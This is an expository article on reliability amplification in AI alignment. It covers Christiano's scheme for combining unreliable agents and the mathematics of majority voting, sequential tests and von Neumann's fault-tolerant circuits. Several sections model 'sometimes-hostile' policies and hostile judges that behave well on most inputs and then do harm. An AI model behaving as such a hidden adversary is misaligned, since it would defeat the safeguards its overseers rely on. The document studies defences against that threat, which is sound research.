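# Reliability amplification: building a dependable agent from unreliable ones

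## Why combining unreliable agents makes failure more likely

Reliability amplification is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. The task is to combine many copies of an agent that usually behaves well into an agent that fails far less often. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed the problem in October 2016. He wanted to build powerful AI systems out of many weaker ones that people already had reason to trust, but a system with many parts has many chances to go wrong.

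Computing hardware has the same problem, but engineers can easily fix it by running a calculation three times and taking the answer that at least two runs agree on. Such fixes let computer scientists treat even an enormous computation as if it never went wrong. Christiano hoped that something similar would work when the parts are agents that deliberate and choose, though he expected that problem to be much subtler.

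### Strong agents from weak ones

A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, that maps what an agent observes to what it does or answers. An *agent* is one running copy of a policy, so a thousand agents can run the same policy at once. Christiano calls a policy *benign* if it behaves acceptably on every input, as opposed to working against its users. This definition doesn't depend on skill, so a policy that replies "I don't know" to every hard question is benign, though nearly useless. A brilliant policy that behaves badly on even one input is not benign.

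*Capability amplification* means using many copies of a weak policy, with more time and computation, to implement a stronger policy. In Christiano's example, someone wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but a question-answering system, A, returns "I don't know". The person can still ask A easier questions: how solubility is measured (by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water), how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person then compares the two figures and reports that sugar is about six times as soluble. A person making three calls to A can therefore answer a question that A alone could not. Christiano writes A⁺ for the amplified policy, which can be very slow. He imagined A running in one second and A⁺ having a day, enough for 86,400 calls one after another and many more in parallel.

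A system that takes a day to respond is of little practical use. *Distillation* addresses this by training a fast model to reproduce the behaviour of the slow amplified system. The fast model will be somewhat weaker than the system it learned from, but a person can consult many copies of it, and together they should be stronger than the previous amplified system. Alternating amplification and distillation produces a series of agents, each built from copies of the one before.

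ALBA, which Christiano proposed in 2016, is a scheme of this kind and a forerunner of what researchers now call iterated amplification. In its code repository, *alba* (under the account name paulfchristiano), he described the system as theoretical for the time being. He ran the code with mocked-up AI capabilities to pin down how the scheme would work, and warned that it had "a number of deal-breaking problems". Unreliability seems to have been one of them, because when he added a voting step in October 2016, he moved one issue from the "will fail" column to the "needs improvement" column.

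The code applies HCH directly after that voting step. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised arrangement that Christiano described in January 2016. A man named Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers each of his sub-questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. This creates an infinitely deep tree of Hughs, each of whom can pass parts of his question to further Hughs. Nobody can build the full tree, but it illustrates where repeated amplification would end up if it could continue forever.

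### How small errors grow

Write ε for the error rate, the probability that one draw of the agent fails, and p = 1 − ε for the probability that it is right. Errors are *independent* if, on a given question, one copy's failure does not change the chance that another copy fails. Now suppose that a combined system consults k copies, that their errors are independent, and that a single failure anywhere spoils the result. All k copies come through with probability (1 − ε)^k, so the combined system fails with probability

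1 − (1 − ε)^k,

which is close to kε as long as kε is small. The three calls in the solubility example, at a 1% error rate each, give a 3% chance of failure. Ten components at 1% give 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%.

Repeating the procedure compounds the failures. If distillation copies the amplified system faithfully, failures included, the next round begins with an agent that fails about 10% of the time and consults ten of those. After n rounds, the final answer depends on k^n draws of the original agent, all of which must succeed, so the failure probability is 1 − (1 − ε)^(k^n). The figures below assume ten calls a round and a person who never errs when combining the answers.

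| Rounds | Draws of the original agent | Failure if ε = 1% | Failure if ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 100 | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 100,000 | nearly 100% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 63.2% |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

Christiano remarked that repeated amplification could quickly push the failure probability towards 1, even if it starts exponentially small. The right-hand column shows this pattern. The number of draws grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so with ten calls a round, making the starting agent ten times as reliable allows only one more round before the system is just as likely to fail. Ten calls is a modest number. In a March 2017 account of the same process, Christiano pictured a person consulting the fast agent thousands of times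 within an hour. At a thousand calls a round, an agent that fails once in a million draws becomes, after two rounds, a system that fails 63% of the time.

That 2017 account includes an argument by induction that every agent in the sequence is benign, because a benign agent amplifies into a benign system, which trains a benign successor. Christiano himself noted a gap in this argument, since each agent may be benign only with high probability, and the probability of error may rise exponentially as the induction proceeds.

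Of the assumptions behind the arithmetic above, independence matters less than one might expect. If k copies each fail with probability ε, the chance that at least one fails is between ε and kε, however their errors are correlated. When the errors are independent and kε is small, the chance is close to kε. If the copies always failed together, the error rate would stay at ε, and a vote among them would not lower it.

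The assumption that one failure spoils everything matters much more. The person still reaches the right conclusion if A puts the solubility of salt at 350 grams instead of 360, but reaches the wrong one if A puts the solubility of sugar at 200 grams. Let s be the probability that a component's failure spoils the final answer. One round then changes the error rate from ε to roughly ksε, so the rate grows only if ks is greater than 1. With ten calls and s = 5%, the error rate halves. A procedure that checks its intermediate answers well enough could therefore gain reliability as it gained capability. Christiano allowed for such a "robust" procedure but preferred to treat reliability as a separate problem, because designing a robust procedure is harder than solving reliability amplification alone.

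The growth from round to round also assumes that the fast model imitates the slow system, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores that an overseer gives its actions, may behave differently. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the overseer gives a wrong score 1% of the time. These errors change the average score of any action by at most 0.01, so a model trained to maximise that average will still avoid a terrible action. Christiano regarded this as a form of reliability amplification that reinforcement learning provides automatically. But it helps only to the extent that training finds the best-scoring behaviour. A model that falls short may still have an appreciable chance of making a bad decision, and amplification multiplies that chance as before.

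### The problem statement

Christiano stated the problem in terms of distributions over policies. Given a distribution A that is ε-close to a benign policy, with ε much smaller than 1, the problem is to implement a distribution A⁺ that is δ-close to some benign policy of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε.

"Implement" means the same as in capability amplification. The builder may use as many copies of A as needed, along with any other tools, and has a fixed period, say a day, to work out how A⁺ reacts to each observation as it arrives. The phrase "of similar capability" rules out a policy that never does anything, which would hardly ever misbehave. Christiano did not specify how similar the capability must be. He called his statement crude and conceded that a fully formal version would be impossible to satisfy without further assumptions about how well-behaved agents come to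 agree.

Closeness here is total variation distance. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. A is ε-close to benign if some distribution over benign policies is within distance ε of A. Christiano described this more simply as drawing an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε.

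The definition matches the picture because A is within ε of a distribution over benign policies exactly when a policy drawn from A has probability at most ε of not being benign. A distribution over benign policies gives non-benign policies probability zero, so if it is within ε of A, then A gives them probability at most ε. Conversely, if A gives them probability at most ε, removing them and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 produces a distribution over benign policies whose distance from A is exactly the probability removed. For example, if a training procedure is equally likely to yield any of 1,000 models, and 990 of them are benign, the procedure is 0.01-close to benign. The definition doesn't limit what the other ten do, so a guarantee has to hold even if they do the worst they could, which is why the picture includes an adversary.

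### Honest mistakes and hostile draws

So far, ε has stood for two different kinds of failure. A *fallible answerer* gets a given question right with probability p and otherwise makes a mistake. Its error rate can be 0.1% on one question and 40% on the next. A *sometimes-hostile draw*, the agent in Christiano's definition, is aligned with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. Here ε is the probability of drawing a hostile agent, which is the same whatever the question. A hostile agent may answer a thousand questions correctly and do harm on the next.

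Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and 100 policies, and each policy fails on its own batch of 100 questions, with no overlap between batches. A randomly drawn policy then has a 99% chance of answering any given question well, but no policy is benign, because each one fails on some questions. If the agent answers only one question, it behaves exactly like a sometimes-hostile draw, which is entirely bad with probability ε = 1%. The two differ when one agent has to handle all 10,000 questions. An agent from this collection is certain to fail on some of them, while the sometimes-hostile draw has a 99% chance of answering them all well.

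Randomness in training is one possible reason a failure might depend on which policy was drawn, rather than on a particular input as one would normally expect. Two runs of the same procedure, with different random starting values, might produce one well-behaved model and one bad one. In that case each training run is one draw, so a thousand copies of one trained model count as a single draw, and independent draws require training separate models.

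The theorems about majority voting concern fallible answerers. In their basic form, they assume that the question has one right answer, that errors are independent, and that each answerer is right with probability p above one half. The results on votes of votes and on voting at every step of a long task start from the same assumptions. The theorems also apply to draws that are sometimes hostile if the question has one right answer and every benign policy finds it, because each draw is then right with probability at least 1 − ε no matter what the hostile ones do.

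They no longer apply when many different actions would be acceptable, or when a decision commits the group to a plan that only one agent understands. For the first case, Christiano proposed that three agents discuss, make proposals and vote on them. For the second, he also required that the agents be able to build a shared plan that the others can continue if one fails. His scheme needs agents of roughly equal ability, and he conceded that it fails outright against a hostile agent much more capable than its peers. His calculations of whether reliability can keep pace with capability likewise treat ε as a property of the draw.

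Neither kind of result helps with an input on which nearly every copy fails. For a fallible answerer, p is then close to zero, and voting makes a wrong answer even more likely. Christiano's statement excludes such inputs, because a policy with even one of them is not benign. He used a separate term, "security amplification", for the task of making them harder to find.

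## Majority voting on a question with one right answer

The simplest way to use spare copies is to ask them all the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose the question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and each copy is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. Suppose also that the vote count is always correct.

### Three copies

A vote among three copies fails when at least two of them are wrong. There are three ways for exactly two to be wrong, each with probability ε²(1 − ε), and one way for all three to be wrong, with probability ε³. The vote therefore fails with probability

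3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

If three copies each err independently 1% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 0.0298% of the time, about one thirty-fourth as often. For a task with ten components that must all succeed, voting on each component reduces the chance of failure from 9.6% to 0.3%, but requires thirty calls instead of ten.

The benefit is much smaller for a worse answerer. The vote lowers the error rate by

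ε − (3ε² − 2ε³) = ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε),

which is positive only while ε is below one half. An error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, but 40% falls only to 35.2%, and 50% stays where it is.

### Adding more voters

Two more votes can change the result only if the existing votes are as close to a tie as an odd number allows and both newcomers side with the losing answer. Write n = 2m + 1 for the number of votes so far and C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m votes out of n, with p = 1 − ε as before. The new pair rescues a wrong majority with probability

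C(n, m) p^m (1 − p)^(m+1) × p²

and spoils a right one with probability

C(n, m) p^(m+1) (1 − p)^m × (1 − p)².

The first minus the second is C(n, m) [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) (2p − 1). This is positive whenever p is above one half, so each extra pair of votes helps, though less than the pair before it.

The result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher published in 1785. The modern form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* assumes that votes are independent and that every voter has the same probability p, above one half, of being correct. For odd numbers of voters, the probability of a correct majority then increases with group size and converges to 1. It converges because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches p as the group grows, and p is more than half.

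According to Swetz and Barnett's *Mathematical Treasures*, Condorcet wrote the *Essai* to give members of a society enough assurance that a group's decisions were correct. For a jury, this meant convicting the guilty and freeing the innocent. For an electorate, it meant choosing whoever would best serve the common good. He assumed voters were honest but could make mistakes, much like the fallible answerers here. A secret ballot isn't enough to make votes independent, since the same misleading evidence can fool every voter at once.

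### How many votes it takes

The theorem promises that enough votes will do, but a builder also needs to know how many. If p is above one half, a majority of n independent votes is wrong with probability at most

exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how to organise unreliable problem-solvers into reliable ones, derives this from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent quantities strays far from its expected value. The majority is wrong only if the share of correct votes, whose expected value is p, falls to one half or lower. That is a shortfall of at least p − ½, and the inequality limits its probability.

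For votes there is also a short proof from scratch. Start a score at 1. Multiply it by √(p/(1 − p)) for each wrong vote and divide it by the same number for each right vote. If wrong votes are in the majority, the score ends above 1. The probability that a positive quantity reaches 1 or more can't exceed its average, so the average final score is an upper limit on the chance of failure. One vote multiplies the score, on average, by

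p × √((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)).

Because the votes are independent, the average score for n votes is [4p(1 − p)]^(n/2). The term 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − 4(p − ½)², and 1 − x is never more than exp(−x). Substituting gives the bound exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

To bring the chance of failure down to a target δ, set the bound equal to δ and solve for n:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2(p − ½)²).

The number of votes needed depends only weakly on the target error rate. Each extra vote multiplies the bound by the same factor, so each tenfold cut in the error rate takes the same number of additional votes, about 115 for p = 0.6. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand, from one failure in a hundred to one in a million, therefore only triples the count, from about 230 votes to about 690.

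The accuracy of the individual answerer matters far more. After n votes, the right answer should lead by about 2n(p − ½), while chance typically moves the lead up or down by about √n. The expected lead is much larger than this random variation only when n is large compared with 1/(p − ½)², so halving p − ½ quadruples the number of votes needed. At p = 0.51, the formula gives about 23,000 votes to reach 99%.

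Computer scientists use the same calculation to study algorithms that make random choices. BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve quickly and usually correctly. *Randomized Computation and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, places a problem in BPP if some fast algorithm gets the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε on every input, for some fixed ε below one half. Other definitions set the probability of success at two thirds, but that constant is arbitrary, according to lecture notes from Boston University. Running an algorithm repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes it more reliable. If each run is correct with probability two thirds, about 1,250 runs reduce the chance of error to below 1 in 2^100.

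It matters that the edge over one half is fixed. If it could shrink exponentially as inputs grew longer, the number of repetitions would grow exponentially, and the algorithm would no longer be fast. Randomised algorithms satisfy the theorem's assumptions unusually well because fresh random numbers make each run independent of the last, and the definition guarantees a success rate above one half on every input. An AI agent's runs are not guaranteed to be independent, or to succeed more than half the time on every input.

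### The threshold at one half

When p is exactly ½, the votes carry no information about which answer is right, so a majority of a thousand votes is no more reliable than a single vote.

When p is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. Because the two answers are symmetric, a majority vote with p = 0.4 is wrong exactly as often as a majority vote with p = 0.6 is right. Three copies at p = 0.4 reach the right answer 35.2% of the time, and 133 copies do so less than 1% of the time. Aksu describes one half as a threshold of the kind found in fault-tolerant computing, because a modest number of components can reach any reliability short of certainty above it, while repetition doesn't help at or below it.

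Somebody who knew that p was 0.4 could take the minority answer. But the votes can't be used to tell whether p is 0.4 or 0.6, because sixty per cent of the copies agree in either case. A strong consensus is equally compatible with a group that is reliably right and one that is reliably wrong. Finding out whether p is above or below 0.5 takes outside evidence, such as the group's record on similar questions with known answers.

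Such a record can also mislead, because p in the theorem is the probability of success on the question at hand. Suppose an answerer has p = 0.9 on half of all questions and p = 0.3 on the other half. It is right 60% of the time overall, which looks safely above the threshold. But a large vote gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so voting lowers overall accuracy to about 50%.

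Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested language models where this distinction matters. They drew repeated answers from 13 models, which they prompted to give the final answer before any explanation. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time on average, and a vote among five agents 34.1%. Yet at least one of thirty agents found the right answer on 54.4% of the problems. Evidently the right answer was often among the votes but was not the most common one.

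### More than two answers

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and voting can then pick the right one even if each answerer is wrong more than half the time. The right answer only has to be more likely than any single wrong one. The vote must also use a plurality rule, where the winner needs more votes than any rival, instead of a majority rule, where the winner needs more than half.

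Suppose that there are M possible answers and that the right one is more probable than every alternative by at least a margin θ. Aksu's version of the bound states that a plurality of n votes fails with probability at most

(M − 1) exp(−nθ²/2).

To see why, take one wrong answer and keep a tally of the right answer's lead over it. Each vote adds 1, subtracts 1 or leaves the tally unchanged, and on average it adds at least θ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the tally ends at zero or below is at most exp(−nθ²/2). Summing this limit over the M − 1 wrong answers gives the bound. With two answers, θ is p − (1 − p) = 2(p − ½), and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

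If each copy chooses the right answer to a five-option question 40% of the time and each wrong answer 15% of the time, a single copy is wrong more often than right. But the right answer leads each wrong one by 25 percentage points, so the bound guarantees 99% reliability with 192 votes. If the copies instead choose one of the wrong answers 45% of the time and the right answer still 40% of the time, each copy is as accurate as before, but the plurality converges on the wrong answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič state the general result that the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of votes if the right answer is the model's single most likely one, and tends to 1 if it isn't.

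Voting therefore works much better when a system's mistakes are scattered than when they agree. In arithmetic, there may be thousands of possible mistakes and little reason to make the same one twice. A trick question may have only one tempting wrong answer, so the vote is again between two options, and each attempt must be right more than half the time for voting to help.

### Stopping at a lead of k

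Fixing the number of votes in advance is wasteful. Suppose p is 0.6 and the first twelve of 133 planned votes all agree. The answer they favour is already right with probability 99.2%, so the other 121 votes will probably change nothing. A fixed number can also be too small. If the 133 votes split 67 to 66, the winner is right with probability only 60%, the same as a single vote.

The alternative is to keep sampling until one answer is k votes ahead. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this rule, under the name "first-to-ahead-by-k", to check each step of a very long task carried out by language models. With two possible answers, the right one wins with probability

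1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Meyerson and colleagues take the formula from the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until he either goes broke or reaches a set fortune. It can also be derived by pairing up sequences of votes. A sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead and contains w wrong votes must contain w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) (1 − p)^w. Switching every vote to the other answer gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k, with probability p^w (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as the second. This ratio doesn't depend on w, so it is the same for every pair, and the odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. Sampling eventually ends with probability 1, so the two answers' probabilities of winning add up to 1, which gives the formula above.

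The average number of votes follows from a similar argument. Write P for the probability that the right answer wins. The final lead of the right answer is k with probability P and −k otherwise, or k(2P − 1) on average. Each vote moves this lead by 2p − 1 on average, so the count takes

k(2P − 1) / (2p − 1)

votes on average.

For p = 0.6 and a target of 99%, Hoeffding's bound gives 4.605/0.02, or about 230 votes (231 to keep the number odd). Summing the binomial probabilities directly gives an exact requirement of 133. With 131 votes, the majority is wrong 1.03% of the time, and with 133 it is wrong 0.98% of the time. For the lead rule, (2/3)^k has to be at most 1/99. A lead of 11 fails 1.14% of the time, so the rule needs a lead of 12, which fails 0.76% of the time and takes about 59 votes on average.

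Part of this saving comes from skipping votes that can no longer change the result. A majority vote of 133 can end as soon as one answer has 67 votes, which happens after about 112 votes on average. The lead rule still needs only about half as many votes and fails less often. The table gives the same comparison for better and worse answerers.

| p | Votes by Hoeffding's bound | Votes by exact count | Lead needed | Average votes with that lead |
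|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 923 | 539 | 23 | 225 |
| 0.60 | 231 | 133 | 12 | 59 |
| 0.75 | 37 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The lead rule still needs many votes when the answerer is weak. When p is close to one half, it needs about ln(1/δ)/(8(p − ½)²) votes on average. That is a quarter of Hoeffding's figure, but both grow in proportion to 1/(p − ½)² as p approaches one half.

The rule is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The test compares two hypotheses by tracking how much more probable the observations are under one than under the other, and it stops when this ratio is high or low enough. Here the hypotheses are "the first answer is right" and "the second answer is right". Each vote for the first answer multiplies the ratio by p/(1 − p) and each vote for the second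 divides it by the same amount. The ratio therefore depends only on the difference between the two tallies, so the test stops when one answer leads by k votes. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

That optimality applies to the average number of votes, and an individual count can run long. At p = 0.6 with a lead of 12, about one count in 22 is still undecided after 133 votes. A fixed panel may be better for a system with a hard deadline, or the system may need a rule for what to do when time runs out.

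The choice of k also depends on an estimate of p. An underestimate only wastes votes, but an overestimate can make failure much more likely than expected. If someone sets k = 12 believing that p is 0.6, and it is really 0.55, the failure rate is 8.3% instead of 0.76%. At p = ½, voting with k = 12 takes 144 votes on average and is no more accurate than a coin toss.

With more than two answers, the rule is to wait until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues know of no exact formula for this case, so they make the cautious assumption that every wrong vote goes to a single rival. Their calculation works only if p is above one half. A simple upper limit on the failure rate covers the other cases. For a wrong answer to win, it must at some point be k votes ahead of the right one. If the right answer has probability p and the wrong one has a smaller probability q, the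 chance of this happening is (q/p)^k. The sum of these chances over all the wrong answers is the upper limit. In the earlier example, with one answer at 40% and four at 15%, a lead of 7 keeps the failure rate below 0.42%, even though each copy is wrong 60% of the time.

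## Votes of votes, and vote counters that fail

Three copies of an agent that take a majority vote can be treated as a single agent, and three such groups can then vote in turn. Christiano relied on this kind of repetition because one vote among three agents may bring only a small gain. The votes form a tree in which agents at the bottom answer the question and each vote takes the majority of three results from the level below. No two votes on the same level draw on the same agents, so if the agents' errors are independent, the errors of those votes are too.

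### Repeating the three-copy vote

If the counts are always correct, each level turns an error rate ε into f(ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³. The reduction, ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε), is zero only at 0, ½ and 1, the fixed points of f. As the tree grows, an error rate below ½ falls towards 0 and one above ½ rises towards 1.

Starting from ε = 0.4, seven levels give error rates of

0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028, 0.0024 and 0.000017.

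The error probability ε falls slowly at first and then very fast. The agent's edge over a coin toss is d = p − ½, and one level of voting turns d into (3/2)d − 2d³. When d is small, the cubic term hardly matters, so each level multiplies d by about 1.5. Once ε is small, f(ε) is close to 3ε², so each level roughly squares 3ε.

### A tree compared with one large vote

Seven levels take 3^7 = 2,187 calls, but a single majority vote can reach the same error rate with 421, a figure found by summing the binomial probabilities. The Hoeffding bound in Aksu gives 549. Sampling until one answer leads by 28 votes takes about 140 calls on average.

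The tree wastes votes because each count passes on only the winner, so a 2–1 result has the same effect higher up as a 3–0 result. If 128 wrong answers fall in the right places, they can defeat the other 2,059. In a single vote among all 2,187 answers, the wrong side would need 1,094. The tree's disadvantage also grows as the target error rate gets stricter. Tripling the calls in a tree adds one level, which roughly squares a small error rate, while tripling the calls in a single vote roughly cubes it.

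Small votes can still use fewer calls. In this example, a tree that stops each count as soon as two answers agree needs about 305 calls on average, while the 421-copy vote needs about 352 even with early stopping.

Small votes are also easier to judge. When the answers are long explanations, somebody has to read them to see which ones agree, and reading three is much less work than reading 421. Builders can place small votes inside a computation to correct an error before later steps depend on it.

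### When the count itself can fail

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann dropped the assumption that votes are always counted correctly. He designed machines in which every component, including those that take the votes, fails with some fixed probability.

Let η be the probability that a count fails, which here means that it returns the opposite of the majority answer. The result is wrong if the count works and the majority is wrong, or if the count fails and the majority is right. One level therefore turns ε into

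(1 − η)f(ε) + η(1 − f(ε)) = η + (1 − 2η)f(ε).

The vote turns the edge d into (3/2)d − 2d³ as before, and the unreliable count then multiplies the result by 1 − 2η. A small edge grows only if (3/2)(1 − 2η) is greater than 1, so η must be below 1/6. At or above that threshold, every level shrinks the edge, and the final answer ends up no better than a coin toss.

Below the threshold, the edge grows until it reaches a new fixed point, where (1 − 2η)(3/2 − 2d²) = 1. Solving for d and converting back to an error rate gives

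½ (1 − √((1 − 6η)/(1 − 2η))),

which is about η + 3η² when η is small. The error rate settles at this floor and never reaches zero. The floor is 1.03% when η is 1%, 5.9% when η is 5%, and 14.6% when η is 10%. The table shows the effect of a 1% counting error on the earlier example.

| Levels | Calls | Error if counts never fail | Error if counts fail 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
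| 1 | 3 | 35.2% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 9 | 28.4% | 29.3% |
| 3 | 27 | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 81 | 10.1% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 243 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 729 | 0.24% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 0.0017% | 1.09% |

The unreliable counts make little difference for the first few levels. By the seventh, the error rate is more than 600 times what it would be with perfect counts, and more levels can't bring it below 1.03%. An agent that starts below that rate gets worse, so one with an error rate of 0.5% would also end up at 1.03%.

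As von Neumann pointed out, a machine can't be more reliable than the component that produces its final output, so the last vote count needs to be dependable. According to *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017), once a noisy computation is reliable, repeating it and taking a majority vote of the outputs makes the error fall exponentially with the number of repetitions. For example, if three separate trees each err 1.03% of the time and an ordinary program counts their results, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time.

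### Agents as judges

When answers are short and in a standard form, a program can count them, and η is practically zero. But Christiano's agents may propose plans or write arguments, and then someone has to decide which proposals agree or which one is best. If another copy of the agent decides, η may be as large as ε. The error rate after a vote is then ε + (1 − 2ε)f(ε), which is higher than ε for any ε between 0 and ½. With agents and judges that each err 10% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 12.2% and takes more computation than asking one agent. A vote of this kind therefore helps only if the agent finds judging easier than answering.

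Von Neumann's failing component also does less harm than a hostile judge would, because it reverses the majority and so sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. If a judge is hostile with probability η, and a hostile judge always returns a wrong answer, the result is right with probability (1 − η)(3p² − 2p³). A fixed point above zero then requires (1 − η)(3p − 2p²) = 1. The largest value of 3p − 2p² is 9/8, at p = ¾, so there is no such fixed point if η is above 1/9. The threshold therefore falls from 16.7% to 11.1%.

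The agents also need a lower initial error rate than before. At η = 10%, the error rate settles at 16.7% if it starts below 33.3%. If it starts above 33.3%, it climbs towards 100%, even though each agent may start out right well over half the time.

Builders can remove the floor by limiting what a judge may do. A judge that must choose one of the three submitted answers can't fail when all three are right. Suppose it fails with probability η whenever there is a wrong answer to choose. If the error rate before the vote is a small ε, the new rate is about 3ηε + 3ε², which goes to zero over repeated votes if η is below one third. With η = 10%, one vote reduces an error rate of 1% to 0.32%, and each further level divides it by roughly three. This only works if the judge can't add anything of its own, because a judge that summarizes three good answers can still write a bad summary.

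### Von Neumann's machines

A tree of votes answers one question many times, but von Neumann wanted a machine that could carry out a long computation, in which each component uses earlier results. If a component combines three different inputs, each wrong with probability at most ε, its output can be wrong with probability up to η + 3ε, so errors accumulate. Voting avoids this because its three inputs are independent attempts at the same answer.

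He illustrated the problem with a memory cell that has a small chance of flipping in every cycle. After enough cycles, the cell is as likely to be wrong as right, whatever it originally stored. He thought the main danger was an irrelevant output, which no longer depends on the input, rather than an incorrect one.

His first design alternates computing with voting. The machine has three copies of everything that leads up to a given step, takes a majority vote on each intermediate result, and then performs the step. Since the step may use three such results, the error rate afterwards can be as high as

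η + 3(η + (1 − 2η)f(ε)).

This stays under control only if η is below 0.73%, far less than 1/6. Components that fail 0.41% of the time give a machine that is wrong about 2% of the time. The 0.73% limit is specific to this design, and von Neumann noted that voting several times between steps would raise it.

The growth in components is much harder to avoid. Every step needs three copies of everything before it, so the total grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of consecutive steps. For 160 steps, that is about 2 × 10^76 components, which von Neumann estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

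His second design, *multiplexing*, avoids both the exponential growth in components and the error floor by never reducing a result to a single signal. A bundle of N lines carries each yes-or-no value. If at least 93% of the lines are on, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% are on, it means no. Anything in between is a malfunction. After each operation, another set of components pushes the bundle back towards agreement. The wiring scrambles the lines first, because lines that come from the same component would otherwise share its errors.

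Von Neumann calculated that with components that fail 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 lines malfunctions about 3% of the time. With 10,000 lines, the rate is below one in a billion. In one of his examples, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds on average, needed bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of the time, though perhaps not for a nervous system. But the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings, because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

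The corresponding design for AI agents would carry many answers through the whole task instead of choosing one after every step. A dependable program would then have to derive the result from the final set of answers, because a single fallible judge at the end would again keep the system's error rate from falling below the judge's own.

### How much noise any design can tolerate

Von Neumann showed that his method fails if η, the probability that a component fails, is 1/6 or more. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, credit Hajek and Weller with proving in 1991 that the same limit holds for *formulas*, a broad class of circuits in which each component sends its output to only one other. If the components have three inputs and fail independently, formulas can compute every yes-or-no function reliably when η is below 1/6,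 but not when it is 1/6 or higher. "Reliably" here means only that the error rate stays below some fixed number less than one half.

Evans and Schulman extended the result to components with any odd number k of inputs. The threshold is

½ − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)),

which is 16.7% for three inputs, 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven. It can also be found from the edge. A vote among k answers multiplies a small edge by k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2) / 2^(k−1), and the unreliable count multiplies it by 1 − 2η. At the threshold, the two factors cancel out. Larger votes thus tolerate worse counters, but a single final count still fails with probability η.

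Components with two inputs tolerate less noise. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Evans and Pippenger, 1998) found an exact threshold of about 8.9% for formulas built from NAND gates, which output "no" only if both inputs are "yes". *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) gives the same limit for formulas built from any two-input gates.

Circuits that use one component's output in several places might tolerate more noise than formulas. For components with three inputs, an earlier bound by Evans and Schulman rules out reliable computation once the probability of failure, η, reaches about 21%. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains this limit in terms of lost information. Each component passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2η)² of the information it receives about an original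 input, and its three inputs provide at most three routes for that information. If 3(1 − 2η)² is no more than 1, the extra routes can't make up for the loss, and the circuit's output carries less and less information about each original input as the number of original inputs grows.

### Boosting: the same formula with retraining

In these constructions, f gives the error rate after a vote only because the errors are independent. In machine learning, the same formula can be obtained without that assumption. The *hypothesis boosting problem* is whether a learning algorithm that does only slightly better than guessing can always be turned into one that is almost perfectly accurate. Each run of the algorithm uses labelled examples to produce a *hypothesis*, a rule for classifying new cases.

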